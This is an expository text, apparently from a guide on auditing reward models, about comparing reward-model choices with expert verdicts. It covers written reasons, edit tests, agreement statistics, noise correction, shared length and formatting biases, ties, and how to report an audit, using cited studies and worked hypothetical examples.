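A flag should override the verdict when the winning output contains an error that could cause serious harm, the other output contains nothing comparable, and the audit is meant to check correctness or safety. A second expert should confirm the error against a reliable reference, without knowing the verdict or the reward model's scores. The methotrexate answers meet these conditions. B leaves out folic acid, which is a fault but much less dangerous than a daily dose. If both answers in a pair contain a potentially fatal error, neither deserves to win, and the auditor should report the pair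 separately.

The auditor should define serious harm before collecting any flags and keep the original verdicts. Suppose the reward model matches 150 of 200 expert verdicts, or 75%. Confirmed flags reverse 12 verdicts, 10 of which the reward model had matched. It loses those 10 matches and gains the other 2, which leaves 142, or 71%. Agreement falls by only four points, but in 10 of the 12 pairs where the experts had picked a dangerous answer, the reward model had picked it too. This suggests that the same features misled both.

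The auditor has to check every pair for errors equally thoroughly, whether or not the reward model agreed with the expert. If the auditor rechecks only the mismatches, every override will turn a mismatch into a match, and the reward model will look better than it is.

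## Written reasons for a choice

Experts can't flag some faults, such as a weak argument, and have to explain them in words. Some annotation projects now routinely ask for such explanations. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), annotators chose the better of two outputs and gave their main reason in one to three sentences.

Suppose an accountant compares two answers to a question about how much depreciation a company should record each year on a machine. The machine costs $60,000, should last nine years and will then sell for $6,000. Answer A divides the full price by nine and gets $6,667. Answer B subtracts the resale value first and gets $6,000, which is correct. The accountant picks B and writes that A ignores the resale value.

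This reason suggests why the accountant preferred answer B, and the auditor can check the claimed mistake in A by redoing the calculation. If accountants give similar reasons for 30 other pairs, the auditor can group those pairs and check whether the reward model often gives high scores to answers with wrong figures. But the accountant may have preferred B for its neat table, found the mistake in A afterward, and written down the mistake because it is the better justification.

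### Sorting reasons into categories

To count reasons, the auditor has to sort them into categories, which researchers call coding. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) did this for professional work in 44 occupations. The tasks came from professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, and many required a spreadsheet, a slide deck or another file. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation received the request, its reference files and two or more deliverables. They ranked the deliverables and explained their ranking in detail. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The deliverables were unlabeled, but the experts may have recognized some of the AI systems by their style, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

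The researchers then grouped the explanations to find out why AI deliverables won or lost against those of human professionals. They gave each explanation one label, or none if the reason was unclear. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 most often lost because they had not fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok, for example, often failed to provide a promised file or ignored the reference data. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting errors. Such errors matter in an audit because a reward model that reads only the text of a slide deck can't detect a broken layout.

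Using one label per explanation makes the label counts easy to read, but it hides secondary reasons. If an expert complains about a wrong total and an ugly chart, the auditor counts only one complaint. An auditor can avoid this by allowing several labels and asking the expert which reason decided the verdict.

An expert can also give a clear reason for a verdict that other experts would reject. Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 deliverables that had lost their comparisons and showed them to other experts in the same occupation. In about 23% of the ratings, the second expert thought GPT-5's version was better. In nearly half, the expert found it acceptable but weaker than the human version, in about 26% bad but not dangerous, and in about 3% catastrophic. A count of the reasons for losing doesn't distinguish between these cases.

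The results also depend on who or what codes the reasons. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues coded about 6,600 reasons in two ways. They searched for typical keywords, such as "accurate" or "wrong" for correctness, and asked a language model whether each reason discussed a given quality.

| Quality | Reasons with a keyword | Reasons according to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% |
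| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% |

The keyword search misses reasons phrased in other words, while the language model may label helpfulness as a reason in almost any comparison. Correctness ranks first under one method and helpfulness under the other. It is therefore a good idea to have two people code a sample independently and report how often they agree.

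Only 5.9% of the reasons mentioned stylistic qualities, such as being friendly or engaging. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their instructions kept annotators focused on substance. That may be true, but the instructions ranked following the request first and correctness second, so annotators knew which reasons would look good. Someone who chose an answer because it was friendlier could still have written about its accuracy.

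### Reasons for a choice the person did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose between faces and then secretly swapped the chosen one for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu tested whether it also occurs when people compare AI answers.

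Fifty people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for online studies, each compared 20 pairs of short answers. For ten of the pairs, a new page then showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. In four of these ten cases, the page showed the answer the participant had rejected. The page didn't label which answer it was, and the participant could no longer see the other one.

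Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps. The other 91% (95% confidence interval: 86.2% to 94.2%) went undetected, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. Wu then examined which answer each written reason was about.

| Content of the written reason | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9.0% |
| Fits the answer the participant had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
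| Fits the swapped answer on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too general to fit either one | 71 | 35.5% |

One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer that mentioned the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky. The next page showed the rejected answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is itself a planet. The participant praised this answer for "specific and accurate information" and cited its statement about the planet's brightness.

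The 42 reasons of this kind show that a specific and confident explanation can be unrelated to the real choice. But among the 111 undetected cases in which the reason fit one of the answers, 62% fit the answer the participant had originally chosen, even though a different one was on the screen. Written reasons therefore seem to contain some information about the choice, though remembering a detail of an answer doesn't prove that the detail determined the choice.

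The figure of 91% probably overstates how many swaps fooled people, because it includes swaps that people noticed but didn't mention. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described them in a final questionnaire without having objected to any. Many of the choices may also have reflected weak preferences. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, and it is easier to lose track of a choice between two answers that seem about equally good.

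The participants were not experts either. A physician who had rejected an answer because of a dangerous dose would presumably notice if the next page showed it as their choice. Wu treats the experiment as a warning about the preferences used to train reward models, but the participants made their choices before the swap, so the experiment is more direct evidence about the reasons they gave than about the choices themselves.

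An audit can at least prevent simple confusion by keeping both outputs on the screen, with the chosen one marked, while the expert writes. The reason given may still not be the true one, as the stockings study showed.

### Reasons written before the verdict

An auditor could also ask for the reason first, so that the expert cannot make it up to defend a verdict already given. But writing the reason first may change the verdict. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 students' preferences for brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who analyzed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who did not. The second group's preferences were very similar to the experts' ratings, according to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*.

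In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analyzed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than a control group's did. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analyzing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria. For example, a student may find it easier to describe a jam's texture than its flavor, and then give texture too much weight. Evaluating many attributes can instead make the options seem more alike.

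Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that people's new attitudes might be better informed after they analyze their reasons. But they argue that the change can have negative consequences, because people often form satisfactory preferences without this analysis. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Timothy Wilson, who had also worked on the stockings study, admitted in 2002 that the 1977 claims about how little people know of their own mental processes had gone too far.

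The jam result may well not apply to experts. The students were ordinary consumers, and the experts' ratings were the standard they failed to match. A tax lawyer can describe what matters in a tax memo better than a student can describe what matters in jam, so the lawyer's first reason is more likely to be a good one. Finding an error in a memo also takes analysis, unlike enjoying jam. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work for the view that having to give reasons makes annotators more careful.

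The course study also implies that filling in a rubric or rating several qualities before choosing may affect which answer experts choose. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* rated five qualities of each answer first. For an audit of overall verdicts, asking for separate ratings afterward is safer.

Even when the verdict comes first, an expert who knows they must give a reason may pick the output that is easier to defend. An auditor can measure these effects by randomly dividing the experts into three groups. One group gives only verdicts, another gives a verdict and then a reason, and the third writes the reason first. All three judge the same pairs, and in some pairs a specialist has planted a serious error in one output. Suppose experts prefer the flawed output in 40% of those pairs when they give only verdicts, and in 25% when they write reasons first. Writing first then seems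 to have made the experts more careful. But the 40% figure may be more relevant if the auditor wants to know how professionals react in ordinary use.

### Reasons as training data

Training AI judges on human reasons has had mixed results. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained a language model to write an annotator's explanation and then name the better answer. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a version trained to give only the choice scored 90.0. Including the reasons lowered the score most on mathematics and code, from 90.9 to 84.9, but raised it slightly on the hardest category of ordinary conversation, from 80.0 to 82.2.

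Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learns why one answer is better more effectively on its own than from people's explanations. They warn that other data might lead to a different conclusion, because theirs covered only about 6,600 general tasks and annotators wrote in whatever form they liked.

The experiment tested whether imitating people's explanations helps an AI judge choose correctly. An auditor, however, reads explanations to find out why an expert and a reward model disagree. The accountant's comment about the resale value shows the auditor which calculation is wrong, whether or not any model could learn from it.

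Two later studies got better results from written reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, an AI judge earned a reward for the correct choice and a bonus if its main criticisms matched those of a human annotator. With a small model, the bonus raised average accuracy on seven tests from 61.6% to 63.4%. The second figure is calculated from the seven scores listed in the paper, which prints the average as 64.8%.

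*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* describes a similar method that splits each human explanation into separate points. The AI judge earns a reward only if it makes the right choice and ranks some of these points high among its reasons. Compared with training on choices alone, this raised the average score on two tests from 76.8% to 82.9% for one model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a larger one. In both later studies the judges could use their own words as long as the substance matched, whereas the *HelpSteer2-Preference* model had to reproduce the annotators' sentences. That may explain the better results, although the models and data also differed.

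The same work also reports that AI judges often make the right choice for a bad reason, a finding that matters more for audits. In one example, a user asks for advertisements of up to 100 characters for something called Tips. The human annotator prefers the second set because the first omits the name, exceeds the limit and uses hashtags, though the second has a fault of its own. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also choose the second set. o3 gives three of the annotator's four points. o3-mini gives none of them and instead praises the emojis and the heading "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether the ads are that short. Both models get full credit under a simple measure of agreement.

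Models fairly often make the correct choice for flawed reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports flawed criticisms behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Training on choices alone can make the reasons worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% after such training.

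The best models in that study found only about 40% of the human annotators' points. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of one annotator's points another annotator would find. Most reward models return only a score, so the auditor has no written reasons from the model to compare with the experts' and has to change the outputs to find out what affects the score.

### The edit test

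Written reasons can be checked in the way described for flagged errors, by showing other experts a corrected version of the output. For written reasons, the check has six steps.

1. The expert gives a verdict, which they can't change later.
2. With both outputs still on the screen, the expert writes the reason and selects the passage that decided it. If no single passage did, the expert says so.
3. The auditor checks any factual claim in the reason against a reliable source, without looking at the reward model's scores.
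4. A specialist corrects the cited fault and leaves everything else unchanged. If the expert instead praised the winning output for something the other one lacks, the specialist removes it from the winner.
5. New experts, who haven't seen the reason, compare the outputs. Half of them get the original pair and half get the edited pair.
6. The auditor compares the two win rates and has the reward model score the output before and after the edit.

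The experts in step 5 should be new because defending a choice may strengthen a person's preference for it. Wu mentions an experiment in which people chose between faces, and swapping their choices influenced what they chose later.

Some of the new experts also need to see the original pair. In *GDPval*, two experts agreed on about 71% of comparisons, counting a tie against a clear preference as half an agreement. Many verdicts would therefore change with a new expert even if the pair stayed the same. If every new expert saw only the edited pair, an auditor would mistake this disagreement for an effect of the edit.

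In the depreciation example, the accountant's claim is correct, since ($60,000 − $6,000) / 9 = $6,000. Of 40 new accountants who see the original pair, 32 (80%) choose B. After a specialist corrects the calculation in answer A, 22 of another 40 (55%) choose B. The mistake therefore seems to account for 25 percentage points of B's win rate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 45 points. If B had still won 80% of the time, the claim would still be true, but the mistake probably wouldn't decide most accountants' choices, and the table would be worth testing next.

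The test concerns accountants in general and can't prove what the first accountant was thinking. Studying a single pair also takes many people, so it is usually more efficient to test many pairs with similar reasons. With 100 pairs, one new expert for each version of each pair, and the same win rates, the interval narrows to roughly 12 to 38 points.

The reward model's scores help to locate its fault. Suppose it gives the original answer A a score of 1.4 and B a score of 0.9. If the corrected A also gets 1.4, the model probably didn't detect the wrong figure. If the corrected A gets 2.0, the model does penalize the mistake, but something else about A raises its score enough to keep it above B.

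Patwardhan and colleagues did something close to an edit test with GPT-5. After finding that it often lost because of formatting, they added instructions to look at its files as images, avoid unusual characters and check the layout. The black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDF files disappeared. Severe formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points.

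This suggests that GPT-5 lost some comparisons because of formatting, as the experts had written. But GPT-5 produced new deliverables instead of corrected copies, and the instructions also told it to check its work for correctness and to be less wordy, so some of the five points may have come from these changes. The effect of formatting could also be larger than five points, since most of the PowerPoint files still had severe errors. Correcting only the layout of the old files would have shown the effect of formatting more clearly.

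The edit test works best for faults that a specialist can fix in a few words. If an expert writes that a memo is poorly argued, the specialist may have to rewrite the whole memo, and then the auditor can't tell which change mattered. Other reasons are too vague to test, like the 71 general ones in Wu's experiment. The auditor should report how many reasons they couldn't test, because the results may not apply to those reasons. Even a small correction can make a passage read better, so it helps to include some pairs in which the specialist makes a similar edit to a passage nobody mentioned.

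Written reasons can't replace the separate tests for order, length and formatting. With several hundred verdicts, the auditor can also compare the reasons with a regression on the choices, like the one Mittal and colleagues used for programmers. If accountants almost never mention tables but regularly choose the answer that has one, the auditor can add a table to the other answer and see whether the next group of accountants still prefers the first.

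## Comparing the reward model with the experts

Written reasons and edited outputs help explain individual verdicts. To judge the reward model as a whole, the auditor compares its choices with all the experts' verdicts. This takes little more than counting, but the count can make a poor reward model look good.

In a hypothetical audit, physicians compare 400 pairs of treatment plans. One physician judges each pair and has to choose one plan. The auditor splits the pairs by whether the physician chose the longer or shorter plan.

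| Physician's choice | Pairs | Reward model agrees | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer plan | 240 | 204 | 85% |
| Shorter plan | 160 | 64 | 40% |
| All pairs | 400 | 268 | 67% |

A rule that always picks the longer plan would agree with the physicians on 240 pairs, or 60%. The reward model agrees with them only seven percentage points more often, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 12 points if the verdicts are independent.

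### Agreement in each group

The reward model's balanced accuracy, the average of its rates in the two groups, is (85% + 40%) / 2 = 62.5%. The length rule gets 100% in one group and 0% in the other, which averages 50%. A judge that picks the longer plan in a random 75% of pairs gets 75% and 25%, which also averages 50%. The reward model must therefore respond to something besides which plan is longer, though not very strongly.

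That something could still be length. According to *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, people tend to favor the longer answer when the difference in length is moderate but the shorter one when it is very large. A reward model that had learned only this pattern would score above 50%, so the auditor should also split the pairs by difference in length.

A report should include both the 67% and the 62.5%. The 67% is still the better forecast of agreement in ordinary use, provided the auditor drew the pairs at random. The 62.5% estimates what agreement would be if physicians chose the longer plan half the time and the two group rates stayed the same.

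The reward model chose the longer plan in 204 + 96 = 300 pairs, or 75%, and the physicians chose it in 60%. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh et al., 2024) measures such a preference as the share of pairs in which a judge chose the output with more of a feature, minus the share in which the judge chose the one with less. For length, this gives 0.20 for the physicians and 0.50 for the reward model.

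The higher figure doesn't prove that the reward model is biased. A judge who couldn't tell which plan was better, but knew that physicians usually choose the longer one, would agree with them most often by always choosing the longer plan. But a language model trained on these scores will learn to write longer plans whether the scores reflect a bias or a sensible guess.

Overall accuracy can hide a reward model's growing reliance on length. Wu trained reward models on a public set of preferences after swapping the winner and loser in some of the pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping half of them, which left only noise to learn from, raised the correlation between the scores and length from 0.16 to 0.39. When Wu used this noisy model to choose the best of up to 64 answers, its own score for the chosen answer kept rising, but the score from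 a reward model trained on the original labels didn't improve.

### Correcting for noisy experts

As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, a comparison with imperfect human labels measures agreement with the annotator instead of correctness. The auditor can still estimate correctness if one output in each pair is truly better and the experts and the reward model make their mistakes independently.

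Suppose a second physician judges the same pairs, and the two agree on 68% of them. Let r be the chance that a physician picks the better plan. The formula for one person's repeated verdicts also works here, because two physicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement between experts = r² + (1 − r)²

Solving for r gives

r = [1 + √(2 × agreement between experts − 1)] / 2 = (1 + √0.36) / 2 = 0.80

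The equation has a second solution, 0.20, which would mean that physicians usually pick the worse plan. The formula simply assumes that they don't.

A perfect reward model would match a physician whenever the physician is right, so on 80% of pairs. Let m be the chance that the actual reward model picks the better plan. It also matches a physician when both are right or both are wrong:

observed agreement = m × r + (1 − m)(1 − r)

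m = (observed agreement + r − 1) / (2r − 1) = (0.67 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.78

An agreement of 67% thus becomes an accuracy of about 78%, almost as good as the physicians' own 80%.

*TripScore* (2025) applies this correction to travel plans. Three planners from a pool of 203 professionals judged each of 1,468 pairs, and could also answer that neither plan was good enough. Two planners agreed 71.69% of the time, which implies that each was 83.9% accurate under a version of the formula for three possible answers. An automatic score matched the planners on 60.29% of pairs, and the correction raises this to 68.9%. As a check, the researchers used the formula to predict how often all three planners would agree, and the prediction of about 59% matched the actual 59.0%. But the check is weak, because with pairwise agreement of 71.69%, three-way agreement couldn't have been below 57.5%. The check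 also can't show whether the planners were right when they agreed.

The correction also magnifies uncertainty. In the invented audit, the 95% interval for observed agreement is about 62% to 72%, which becomes 71% to 86% after the correction. If second physicians had judged only 100 of the pairs, their agreement could plausibly be from 59% to 77%. That uncertainty alone would let the corrected accuracy range from 90%, if they agreed 59% of the time, to 73%, if they agreed 77% of the time.

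### Why the correction fails when mistakes are shared

If every physician and the reward model always pick the longer plan, they agree on every pair, and the formulas give all of them an accuracy of 100%, even if the long plans are full of padding.

A less extreme case also fits the invented audit exactly. In 80 of the 400 pairs, one plan is longer and looks so much more thorough that every physician and the reward model pick it, whether or not it is better. In the other 320, their mistakes are independent. Two physicians agree on 272 of the 400 pairs (68%), so they agree on 192 of these 320, or 60%. The reward model matches a physician on 268 − 80 = 188 of them, or 59%. The formulas then give the reward model an accuracy of 70% on the 320 pairs, which is about 223 correct choices. Its accuracy on the other 80 depends on how often the longer plan is better.

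| Pairs of the 80 in which the longer plan is better | Reward model's correct choices | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 303 | 76% |
| 40 | 263 | 66% |
| 0 | 223 | 56% |

All three cases produce the audit's 204 and 64 matches and its 68% agreement between physicians. The auditor can't tell from the verdicts which case is true, and the corrected figure of 78% is too high in all of them.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, simulated two correction methods. One recovered the new test's true accuracy well when the two tests made independent mistakes, but both failed when the mistakes were clearly correlated. A constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*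 shows that correlation can make a new test look better than it is. The new test detects 80% of cases and the older test detects half, but if their results among sick patients have a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows that a classifier no better than a coin toss can get a fairly high score against an imperfect reference.

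If the reward model had matched the physicians on 82% of pairs, the formula would give it a corrected accuracy of 103%. A result above 100% suggests that the model and the physicians make some of the same mistakes, although a small excess can also be due to chance. A result of 100% or less is not evidence that their mistakes are independent.

Testing whether a model could replace an expert doesn't solve the problem either. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with a language model's label and recalculates the agreement. By default, the model passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than about 10%, with an allowance for chance. With the best prompt for each model, language models passed in 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The test treats anything the human annotators have in common as signal,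 so if physicians share a preference for longer answers, a model with the same preference is more likely to pass.

To find out how often the reward model and the experts are wrong about the same pairs, the auditor needs pairs where the correct answer is known. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses grade-school mathematics, where anyone can check the answer, and varies how wordy the answers are. If a reward model picks a wrong answer because of the wording, the auditor can identify the error without a human verdict.

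For treatment plans, a specialist can take 100 pairs and plant a serious error in the longer plan of each. Suppose physicians choose the flawed plan in 30 pairs and the reward model chooses it in 40. If their mistakes were independent, both would choose the flawed plan in about 12 pairs. If both choose it in 24, the reward model fails on 80% of the pairs that physicians get wrong and on only 23% of the others, so its agreement with physicians is weak evidence that it can catch such errors.

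### Biases that people and reward models share

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied which surface features sway reward models and people. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to increase one feature, such as length, list formatting or technical jargon, while changing as little else as possible. Four reward models scored both versions, and people compared 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgments per pair. Crowdworkers judged every feature except vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves.

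The reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. This shared preference is enough to produce high agreement, since two judges who each picked the structured version in a random 89.5% of pairs would agree on 81% of all pairs.

The reward models differed from people on other features. They scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Annotators usually choose longer answers, but here the extra text was mostly padding, because the rewriting instruction asked for a longer answer with nothing else changed. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer often contains more useful information, so an audit that uses only such pairs may not reveal that the reward model also rewards padding.

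Two judges can have similar average preferences and still make different mistakes. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, yet they disagreed with the majority of people on 40.6% of those pairs. Two judges who each chose the flattering answer at random half of the time would disagree on 50%. The reward models and people therefore seem to have liked flattery in largely different pairs. The auditor has to check pair by pair whether mistakes coincide, as in the test with planted errors.

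Removing a shared bias can lower agreement even if it improves the reward model. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models against list formatting, disagreement with people on the list-formatting pairs rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The rise is small enough to be due to chance, and people may have had good reasons to prefer lists. Still, a developer who tries only to maximize agreement has no incentive to remove a bias that the experts share.

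Language models used as judges also resemble people in which features influence their choices. Oh and colleagues ranked features by their influence on human choices and on those of AI judges, and the two rankings correlated at up to 0.822. This similarity is useful if people respond to the right features, but it makes an AI judge a poor independent check on human verdicts. None of this evidence comes from specialists judging work in their own field, so experts may have fewer of these biases, or different ones.

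*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that training can greatly amplify a slight preference for length in the data, and argues that correcting one bias can shift optimization pressure to another. After a developer fixes a length problem, the next audit should therefore test for formatting and flattery as well as length.

### How ties change the result

In their study of research reports, Hwang and colleagues let experts declare ties and counted a disagreement when one of two experts declared a tie and the other chose a winner. By this rule, the experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs. The researchers report that giving these cases half credit raises agreement to 82.9%.

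Giving half credit when only one expert called a tie can't raise agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. Even if all of the remaining 45.0% of pairs were such cases, agreement would reach only 77.5%. The researchers probably gave full credit, which would produce 82.9% if such cases made up 27.9% of the pairs. Half credit would then give about 69%. On this reading, the experts chose opposite reports in only 17.1% of pairs, and most of their disagreement was about whether either report was better.

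Ties are a further problem because reward models' scores are almost never exactly equal. Hwang and colleagues treated two automatic scores as tied if they differed by less than a threshold, which they set so that the automatic score had about as many ties as the experts.

The choice of rule can matter more than the quality of the reward model. Suppose the physicians in the invented audit had judged another 100 pairs and called them all ties.

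| Rule | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the physicians' ties | 268 / 400 | 67.0% |
| Give half credit for them | (268 + 50) / 500 | 63.6% |
| Count them as mismatches | 268 / 500 | 53.6% |
| Let the reward model tie as well | 273 / 500 | 54.6% |

For the last row, the auditor treats the 100 pairs with the closest reward model scores as ties. The physicians also called 40 of these pairs ties. The reward model had matched a physician's choice on 35 of the other 60, and those no longer count as matches, so the total number of matches is 268 − 35 + 40 = 273.

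*Ties Matter* (2023), a paper on automatic scores for translations, treats a tie as a third answer and reports tied and untied pairs separately. In the example, the reward model also ties 40 of the 100 pairs that the physicians tied, and it picks the same winner as the physicians in 233 of the other 400 pairs (58%). These two figures are easier to interpret than any of the four in the table.

### Disagreement as information

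The noise correction assumes that each pair has a right answer and that an expert who disagrees has made a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why annotators disagree. It uses two datasets in which several people judged the same answers. Annotators had opposing preferences on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, excluding pairs on which people had at most slight preferences.

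The researchers then sorted samples of these pairs by ten possible causes, and a pair could have more than one. The most common was the amount of detail, in 38% of the sampled pairs from one dataset and 44% from the other. For example, one answer to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift had 356 words, and the other had 53. In about a fifth of the disagreements, the request was unclear and the two answers were based on different readings of it. Errors in an answer contributed to only 14% and 24% of the sampled pairs, respectively. Most of the prompts were open-ended requests from ordinary users. Treatment plans probably leave more room for errors than such requests, but physicians can also reasonably differ on how much detail a plan needs.

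Reward models don't seem to detect when people are divided. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap between a model's scores for two answers is smaller on divided pairs than on pairs where people agree. A useful measure would rank a divided pair below an agreed one well over half of the time. Ordinary reward models did so in 40% to 49% of cases, slightly worse than chance. Models that predicted a range of scores for each answer reached 55% to 65%, and the best of them predicted people's choices about as accurately as ordinary models.

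When experts disagree about a pair, a reward model can't match all of them, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a fault. But the model can still be too confident. Suppose its scores for two plans differ by 2, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that 88% of experts should choose the higher-scoring plan. If only 55% do so over many such pairs, the scores overstate how much the experts agree.

Individual experts can also be hard to predict. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model reproduce the scores nine experts in language processing and information technology gave to business proposals. Without adaptation, the model exactly matched one expert's score in 34% of cases and another's in 2%. An audit should therefore also report agreement for each expert.

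Lin and colleagues also gave the model the experts' own descriptions of their criteria. This lowered its accuracy for seven of the nine experts, compared with giving it only their professional background. The experts may have relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words. However, they wrote the descriptions after the scoring, and another model might have made better use of them.

When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were unchanged and the rest moved by one point. The paper does not report how many scores this involved, and the percentages could come from as few as eight, so this is only weak evidence of how much experts' judgments change.

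The model's accuracy varied widely by quality, averaging 36% for technical validity and 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that qualities are easier to predict if an expert can judge them from the proposal alone. But accuracy was also relatively high for market size, at 34%, which they had earlier listed among the qualities that often require outside knowledge. Their explanation is plausible but needs a separate test.

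### Sorting the mismatches

In 96 of the invented audit's 132 mismatches, the reward model scored the longer plan higher and the physician chose the shorter one. The auditor has to find out which of them was wrong, and also check some of the matches, because the model and the physician can agree and both be wrong.

1. The auditor mixes all 132 mismatches with a random half of the 268 matches, and removes the verdicts and scores.
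2. Three new physicians review each pair independently. They have more time than the first group, look up doses and guidelines, and write down what decides the choice.
3. If a checkable fact settles the pair, such as a dangerous dose in one plan, whoever chose the worse plan is at fault.
4. If no such fact exists but all three reviewers make the same choice for similar reasons, the auditor records a probable fault.
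5. If the reviewers split, or agree that either choice is reasonable, the auditor records an open disagreement and what each side valued.

If the reward model gives reasoning, the reviewers should not see it, because it might persuade them. Another AI model is a poor referee. *JABER* (2026) notes that AI judges with similar training data or instructions tend to make the same errors, so several of them may provide much less independent evidence than you would expect from their number.

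Unanimous reviewers can be wrong too. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes examples that crowdworkers had unanimously labeled "consistent". In 37.9% of them, both the original label and the more carefully established one were "inconsistent". Physicians with time and references should do better, but they may still prefer longer answers. When one answer is much longer than the other, the auditor can ask them which of the additional passages would change a patient's treatment.

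Suppose the review gives these results. The last column doubles the figures for matches because the reviewers saw only half of them.

| Finding | Mismatches (132) | Matches reviewed (134) | Estimate for all 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reward model at fault | 70 | – | 70 |
| Only the physician at fault | 22 | – | 22 |
| Both at fault | – | 18 | 36 |
| Both right | – | 94 | 188 |
| Open disagreement | 40 | 22 | 84 |

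The reviewers settled an estimated 316 pairs. The reward model was right on 188 + 22 = 210 of these, or 66%, and the physicians on 188 + 70 = 258, or 82%. If the auditor had reviewed only the mismatches and assumed that every match was correct, the reward model would have appeared right on 290 of 360 settled pairs, or 81%.

The review also tests whether the reward model and the physicians made mistakes independently. The reward model was wrong on 106 of the 316 pairs and the physicians on 58, so if their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 19 pairs. The review estimates that both were wrong on 36, with a 95% interval of roughly 23 to 54 from the sampling of matches. Some of this overlap may come from difficult pairs, so the auditor should check whether both chose the longer plan in most of the 18 shared mistakes the review found.

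Each category calls for a different response. The developer can look for a common cause of the 70 reward model faults and test a suspected cause by editing outputs. The 22 physician faults may be due to unclear instructions or too little time. The open disagreements should not count as errors on either side. Some may be part of preference cycles, which no single score can reproduce. If the open disagreements mostly concern one choice, such as how much detail a plan should have, the developer has to decide whom the system is meant to serve.

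### What the audit report should state

Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the experts' level of specialization, the set of systems and the disagreements along with any agreement figure. For an audit of a reward model, a reader needs at least the following:

- how the auditor chose the pairs, which systems wrote the outputs, and how many pairs dropped out at each step;
- who the experts were, what they could answer, how long they took, and how many verdicts each gave;
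- agreement overall, for each expert, and separately for pairs in which the longer or shorter output won, next to the result of the length rule;
- confidence intervals that allow for several verdicts from the same expert;
- how often two experts agreed, and how often an expert repeated the same verdict;
- the rule for ties, with results for tied and untied pairs;
- any adjustment of the verdicts for length, with the unadjusted results beside it;
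- any noise-corrected accuracy, with the evidence that mistakes were independent, or a statement that nobody tested this;
- the results of sorting both mismatches and matches, including how many pairs remained open;
- the verdicts and scores themselves, if privacy allows, so that others can repeat the calculation with different rules.
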